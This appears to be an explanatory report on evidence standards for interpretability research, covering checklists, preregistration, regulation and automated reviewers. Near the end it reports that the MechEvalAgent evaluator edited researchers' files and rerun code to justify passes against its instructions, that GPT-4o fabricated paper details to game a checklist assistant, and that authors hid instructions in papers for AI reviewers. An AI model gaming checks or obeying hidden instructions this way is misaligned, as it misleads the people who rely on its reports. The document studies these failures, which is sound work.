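A requirement to test claims by intervention would have made no difference, because both original papers did that, but a required null control would have helped. Stander and colleagues trained 228 networks, so training a few more on modular addition would have taken little extra work and would have shown that the interventions could not distinguish the coset account from alternatives.

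A rule that separated observations from claims about algorithms would have helped even more. "Each neuron's weights come from one representation" and "each neuron's values are constant on cosets" are compatible. The papers contradicted each other only in their claims about which algorithm the networks use. More modest claims would have left two partial findings and an open question, although someone would still have had to discover the missing structure.

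In the original studies, the second team deliberately copied the first team's setup, so it is misleading for Lan and colleagues to say that the experimental methods made the studies impossible to compare. The larger problem was that both teams' explanations were incomplete and neither team had a test that could show this.

### Conferences and independent teams

Conference organisers have authority because they can reject papers, which is why Lin and Liu address their disclosure rules to NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. Lin and Liu cite econometrics as a precedent. Researchers in that field who claim that one thing causes another normally explain early in their papers what justifies the conclusion. Economists still argue about causes, but their readers know which assumptions to challenge.

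Conferences usually review a paper only once, and their reviewers may know little about interpretability. Reviewers who do know the field are often judging competitors or colleagues, and may hesitate to demand controls that they leave out of their own work. Conferences also have no authority over a laboratory's website or a developer's safety assessment.

Independent teams can keep testing a claim after publication. Second Look Research, for example, aims to publish open-source replications of work on interpretability and AI safety. Such teams may have plenty of expertise, as the group-operations case shows, but they can't make anyone correct a paper, and they need permission to study a closed model. They also have interests of their own. Wu and colleagues were promoting a new explanation when they criticized the old ones, although they reported that the new one failed on about half of their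 networks.

Cooperation between teams can make criticism easier. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of causing offence. But a standard can't depend on every researcher being that generous. Lan and colleagues point out that checking small parts of other people's papers brings little prestige, especially for researchers under pressure to publish new results.

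### A platform for continuous review

Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers would review work at any time and develop shared guidelines. It would host replications, negative results and unfinished experiments that don't fit in a paper. A researcher could question a single plot, or copy someone else's abandoned experiment and continue it. The platform would record each person's reviews and partial contributions so researchers could show them to employers, as programmers do with their public code.

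Guidelines would come from these discussions. For example, if a study found that a certain test exposes faulty circuits, someone could open a page proposing that all circuit studies use the test, and others could object if they found a flaw in the study. A professional auditor could read the whole argument before deciding whether to adopt the rule, and would receive updates if the evidence changed.

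The guidelines would set minimum requirements and otherwise leave researchers free to choose their methods. Biology has had similar guidelines since 2001, when researchers published MIAME. It lists the minimum information that others need to interpret and reproduce a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. A list for circuits might include the ablation method, prompts, code and thresholds.

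The platform would draw on much of the field's expertise, but it would have no authority unless a conference, company or regulator adopted its guidelines. The people most motivated to edit a guideline may be those whose work it would help or hurt. Lan and colleagues suggest verifying experts, allowing anonymous reviews and letting readers filter comments by the reviewer's expertise. Somebody would still have to decide who counts as an expert, and in a small field, many of those experts will have worked together.

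The proposal also depends on researchers using the platform, which has no users yet. Lan and colleagues plan to gauge interest through surveys and workshops. They leave open who would govern the guidelines, how anyone would enforce them, and how to check frontier models too large to test exhaustively.

### Laboratories

For closed models, the developer has the most expertise and often the only access. It also decides what to publish, as Anthropic does with the internal findings in its safety assessments. Lan and colleagues credit leading researchers with rigorous internal verification, but outsiders can't see most of that process.

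A company that reports findings about the internals of a model it sells has a conflict of interest. It will prefer a finding that explains away worrying behaviour to one that delays a release. Even an honest team may stop looking once it has a reassuring explanation, and readers will not know about analyses that the company left out.

A developer could address part of this without releasing its weights. For each finding about a model's internals, it could publish the controls it ran, any methods that gave a different answer, and the result that would have led it to drop the claim. It could also let an outside team choose and run some of the tests. Publishing more detail would not be enough on its own, because the developer would still choose what to include.

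### Regulators and the EU AI Act

Regulators can compel a company to provide evidence. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, which follows the EU's AI Act as amended in July 2026, the Act already requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. These systems include tools for screening job applicants. The Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents of the documentation, starting with basic facts such as the system's purpose, its version and how it interacts with other software.

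Two later items in Annex IV are more relevant to interpretability. In the amended text quoted in *Explanation Multiplicity*, they call for "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret the outputs. A company could try to meet the first requirement with a circuit. It might also be enough for the company to describe how it designed the system, without making any claim about what the network learned.

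Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

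The request for an explanation goes to the deployer, such as an employer using the system, who may have no access to the model's internals. The employer could explain that the system ranked applicants, that a manager reviewed the top 20, and that missing qualifications lowered the applicant's rank. The employer could give this explanation without identifying a circuit in the model, but would need evidence that the missing qualifications affected the ranking.

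Neither Article 86(1) nor the quoted items in Annex IV mention activations, circuits or any other evidence from inside a model. Lan and colleagues find that some regulators elsewhere also specify what an explanation must achieve but not how to produce it. In 2023, for example, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that if they refused credit because of someone's spending, they had to identify the specific behaviour rather than give a generic reason. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2025 draft guidance on medical devices emphasises clear interpretation but acknowledges that the AI in authorised devices is often hard to explain.

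White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the July 2026 amendment delayed key duties and eased requirements for some kinds of business. The rules for high-risk systems in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act treats general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems. Annex IV therefore may not cover a developer's research claims about its own language model.

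Regulators would need technical help to set a useful standard. In the IOI study of 15,840 specifications, the combination of ablation method and altered prompts accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, while the evaluation metric accounted for only 0.7%. But as Mahale points out, the metric had the largest effect on the claims that a company would file. A regulator who looked only at circuit size might reasonably require everyone to use the same ablation method, which would leave most of the disagreement in place. Regulators could avoid choosing which setting to standardize by using Mahale's filability rule, which depends only on how many of the settings agree.

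The companies that the rules would cover have much of the necessary expertise. Regulators could depend less on those companies by paying independent teams to test proposed requirements on open models, and by giving those teams access to closed models when a safety decision depends on a finding about a model's internals. The teams would need secure funding to criticise a developer freely.

### Early standards and false confidence

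Some researchers worry that the field is too young for standards and that early rules would discourage new methods. Lan and colleagues reply that they want to start drafting and revising standards, not impose a finished framework. They say nobody should adopt or trust an audit system until researchers have tested and refined it in practice. Starting early would reveal where researchers disagree, and waiting could leave a literature too large and varied to organise.

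They also expect general approaches such as activation patching, steering and circuit discovery to last, even as particular techniques change. They compare this to software engineering, where good habits have lasted longer than many tools.

The comparison is only partly convincing, because researchers' understanding of the lasting methods has changed too. A rule written in early 2023 might have accepted any successful patch as causal evidence, because Makelov and colleagues had not yet shown that a patch can work through a dormant pathway. Once they had, experts could have added a check for this to a revisable guideline. If a regulator had written the old rule into law, it would have been harder to change. This is a reason to put only general duties in legislation and leave technical tests to a document that experts can update.

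A study could also pass a checklist and still be wrong. Lan and colleagues accept this and describe guidelines as one part of an evaluation, not a definitive test of quality. They propose that auditors report what remains uncertain when a researcher could not run a recommended test. But a company or a busy reader may remember only that the study passed. The coset paper could have met requirements for ablations, interventions and public code, even though its interventions gave similar results in networks where its explanation could not be true.

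Lin and Liu respond to the related concern that authors would fill required sections with standard phrases. They want reviewers to look for assumptions that matter to the particular claim and for results that could count against those assumptions, and they provide templates for each method. Templates would help authors who don't know what to disclose, but they would also make it easier to paste in a list without thinking. A reviewer would therefore still need to know the method well enough to notice a missing assumption.

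## Whether checklists, registration and automated review work

Nobody enforces an evidence standard for interpretability papers yet, so researchers can't measure the effects of one. Biomedical journals have imposed several kinds of rules, and researchers have measured their effects, sometimes in randomised trials.

### Checklists at biomedical journals

In 2010, an expert group published the ARRIVE guidelines, which list what a paper on animal experiments should report, such as how the researchers chose the number of animals and whether they randomly assigned them to groups. Many journals endorsed the guidelines, but reporting hardly improved. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested whether reporting would improve if a journal required a completed checklist.

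The researchers randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* between March and June 2015 into two groups. For 845 of them, the journal told the authors that review could not proceed until they completed the checklist and gave the page where they had addressed each item. The other 844 went through the usual process. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial. The journal eventually accepted 672 manuscripts, 332 from the checklist group and 340 from the other. Two trained assessors scored each accepted manuscript against the guidelines without knowing its group, and a third settled disagreements.

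No manuscript in either group met all the relevant requirements, of which there were up to 38. The median manuscript met 39.5% of them in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other. Compliance improved significantly for only one requirement, full details of animal husbandry such as food and lighting, where it rose from 52.1% to 74.1% of manuscripts. Only about 19% of manuscripts in each group reported blinding, which matters more for deciding whether to believe a result.

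Hair and colleagues designed the trial to detect a rise from 30% to 50% on a single requirement, so it could have missed smaller improvements. In an unplanned analysis, 41.5% of the checklist group stated whether they had assigned animals at random, compared with 29.1% of the other group.

The journal also did little to enforce the demand. If authors ignored it twice, the journal sent their manuscript on anyway, and nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. An author could fill in a page number for every item without changing the paper.

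The Nature journals had more success. From May 2013, they required researchers to complete a shorter checklist while revising life sciences papers. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compares papers from before and after the change. Among those on live animals, the number that covered randomisation, blinding, sample size and excluded animals rose from none of 203 to 31 of 181. In similar papers from other publishers, the number was one of 164 before and one of 189 after.

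This comparison was not randomised, and the checklist was part of a wider change in editorial policy, so other parts of that policy may explain some of the improvement. But the papers from other publishers make a general trend an unlikely explanation. Authors revising a paper for a Nature journal are also close to a valuable publication, which presumably makes them more willing to cooperate.

Results from software that scores papers for rigour fit this account. According to *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric*, the average score in *Nature* rose by nearly two points over a few years, around the time the journal was pressing authors on these items. *PNAS*, another leading journal, published several reports calling for more rigour, but its average rose only from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019.

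Asking peer reviewers to apply reporting checklists doesn't seem to work. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* reports two randomised trials in which journals asked reviewers to check that manuscripts covered certain items. The published articles were not substantially more complete. The paper suggests that unpaid reviewers are already busy and may know the guidelines no better than authors do. Authors may also have ignored reviewers who raised the right points.

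### Registering outcomes in advance

Registration publicly records what researchers intend to measure before the results come out, whereas authors fill in a checklist when the results are already known. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

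Registration could have this effect by preventing researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. Suppose a drug does nothing, and each of ten unrelated outcomes has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%.

Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to make that measure the main one after seeing the results, the success rate might have looked similar to the rate before 2000.

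However, the study can't separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. The institute also became directly involved in running most of the trials. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some explanations, such as a move away from placebos, which about 60% of trials used in both periods. They do not claim that registration caused the decline.

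Another difficulty is that 12 of the 25 later trials on their list were first funded before the 1997 law that created the registry, so the researchers can't have registered them before starting. Registration could still have stopped the researchers from switching outcomes at the end.

Major journals began to require trial registration soon after 2001, but many researchers ignored the requirement for years. *Registration of published randomized trials* estimates that 25% of trials published in 2005 were registered, rising to only 52% of those published in 2015.

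Interpretability researchers have a similar freedom to choose among metrics, ablation methods and thresholds, and Mahale's circuit study shows that they can register these choices in advance. But a heart trial takes years and involves hundreds of people, whereas a circuit search on GPT-2 small is quick enough to run in private, so a researcher could try several versions and then register the one that worked. Registration would be more convincing if the plan committed the researcher to a test they could not have already run, such as one on prompts that someone else was keeping secret.

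### The NeurIPS checklist

Machine learning has a checklist too. Authors who submit a paper to NeurIPS must answer 15 questions and justify each answer. The questions include whether the abstract matches the results and whether the paper reports error bars. Under the guidance, authors should already point out strong assumptions and discuss how much the results depend on them, which is close to what Lin and Liu want to add.

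In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) offered conference authors an assistant based on GPT-4 that compared their checklist answers with the text of the paper. Use was voluntary, and reviewers never saw the results. Authors made 234 submissions to it, covering 184 papers. The assistant recommended improvements on at least 8 of the 15 questions for every submission, and on 12 or more for most, so it did little to separate careful papers from careless ones.

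About 70% of the 63 authors who answered surveys before and after using the assistant found it useful, and a similar share planned to change their paper or their checklist answers. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 complained of inaccuracy and 14 of excessive strictness. In one case, the assistant mistook a thought experiment for a real one and asked for details of the setup.

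The experiment had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the papers got better. Authors submitted 40 of the papers twice, and more than half of the justifications they rewrote at least doubled in length. The longer justifications may reflect improvements to the papers or only better answers to the checklist.

Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether authors could cheat. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications over three rounds of feedback while leaving the papers unchanged. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. In some cases, GPT-4o made up hardware details that weren't in the paper or a web address for the code, and the assistant accepted the answer.

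GPT-4 is far behind current models, so its mistakes are weak evidence of how accurate a new assistant would be. A better model would probably notice that the hardware was missing from the paper. But if the paper itself had included the same fabricated claim, even careful reading would not have revealed it.

### Reading a claim and rerunning it

Lan and colleagues had a language model apply a checklist to a toy explanation of the IOI circuit. They told the model to mark an item as unmet if the evidence was missing or unclear, but it saw only the text. A sentence stating that the circuit beat a null baseline could therefore satisfy the checklist even if nobody had run that baseline. Such a tool is useful for reminding authors what they have left out, but not for verifying their claims. Lan and colleagues suggest that future systems could also run the code.

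Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent, an automated evaluator that runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They tested it on 30 pieces of interpretability research. Human researchers produced ten of these for published projects. An AI agent produced the other 20, ten by replicating known results such as the IOI circuit and ten by investigating open questions such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

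The evaluator works through a list of pass-or-fail items in three areas:

- *Coherence*: It compares the plan, the code, the recorded results and the conclusions, and looks for adequate effect sizes and statistical tests. One report concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" an IOI circuit, although the circuit had retained −4.2% of the model's performance.
- *Reproducibility*: It runs the code, then repeats the study in a fresh session without seeing the report, and a separate agent compares the results. In one replication, a correlation came out at 0.72 instead of 0.66, because the original code had used only the first 20 examples and the report did not mention it.
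- *Generalisability*: It tries the finding on another model and on new data, and tries any new method on a similar task. One successful example is enough to pass.

Human experts assessed the same work with the same list, running the code themselves. The evaluator agreed with them on more than 80% of items. It caught 67 of the 87 problems they found and raised 51 others. The experts averaged 2.2 hours per project, while the evaluator usually needed less than 30 minutes for the AI agent's work and about an hour for the human researchers' work.

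The human expert and the evaluator each caught problems that the other missed. The expert saw nothing wrong with the correlation from 20 examples. The evaluator missed that one neuron's reported effect came only from a translation task rather than from the average across all tasks.

The evidence for the evaluator's accuracy is weaker than it appears from these numbers. The three experts also co-wrote the paper, and only one of them judged each project, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed. Nobody outside the team confirmed that the 51 extra problems were real. The count of 51 is itself doubtful, because the per-project averages in the paper's appendix add up to about 137.

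The scoring rule probably produced some false alarms. Bai and colleagues ran the evaluator three times and failed an item if any run failed it. If each run wrongly failed 5% of sound items, and the errors were independent, about 14% would fail overall. When they used the majority result instead, agreement with the experts rose to 89.4%.

Some agreement would also occur by chance. The evaluator passed about three quarters of the items, and two judges who each passed three quarters at random would agree 62.5% of the time.

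Bai and colleagues also tested two restricted versions of the evaluator, one that read only the report and one that could read the code but not run it. Their agreement with the experts averaged about 45%. This comparison makes reading look weaker than it is, because many items, such as whether the code runs without errors, cannot be settled from a report. The restricted versions tended to fail these items. A fairer test would use only questions that a careful reader could answer.

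Still, access to the code reveals problems that a reader of the paper would miss. One published project reported a probing analysis and a test of resistance to attacks, but its repository contained no code for either.

The evaluator also needs supervision. In early runs, it sometimes edited the researchers' files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to files and tracked every change. It also sometimes altered code it was supposed to rerun unchanged, and it tended to resolve ambiguous items in the researchers' favor.

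Rerunning an experiment can't show that it was the wrong experiment to run. The misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 small would cut the logit difference just as much the second time, and the interventions behind the coset explanation would give the same results. Catching either error requires a control that the original researchers did not run, and the evaluator's list includes neither null controls nor a check of the natural pathway.

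### Features of an effective rule

In these cases, rules seem to have worked better when somebody could withhold something authors wanted. *PLOS ONE* let authors ignore its request, while the Nature journals asked for the checklist when authors were close to publication. The two cases differ in other ways, including the length of the checklist, so this is only suggestive. Even at the Nature journals, about five in six papers failed to cover all four items. The trials with peer reviewers suggest that adding enforcement to the duties of busy volunteers will not be enough for interpretability.

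Automated checks could make this job practical. A check that runs the code is harder to fool than one that reads a justification, though an author could still write code that just prints the expected numbers. Bai and colleagues note that some authors have already hidden instructions in their papers to get better scores from AI reviewers. Unlike Goldberg and colleagues, however, they did not test whether anyone could cheat their own evaluator.

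A conference could combine these features for circuit claims. Authors would register their metric, ablation method and threshold, and submit code that accepts any set of prompts. The conference would run the code on prompts the authors had never seen and on a copy of the model with random weights. It would return the paper if the results failed either test.

Nobody has tried this, but a conference could test it as *PLOS ONE* did, by applying the rule to a random half of submissions. Independent assessors could then judge whether each accepted paper's main claim matched its evidence. With about 90 papers in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share of papers whose main claim matched.
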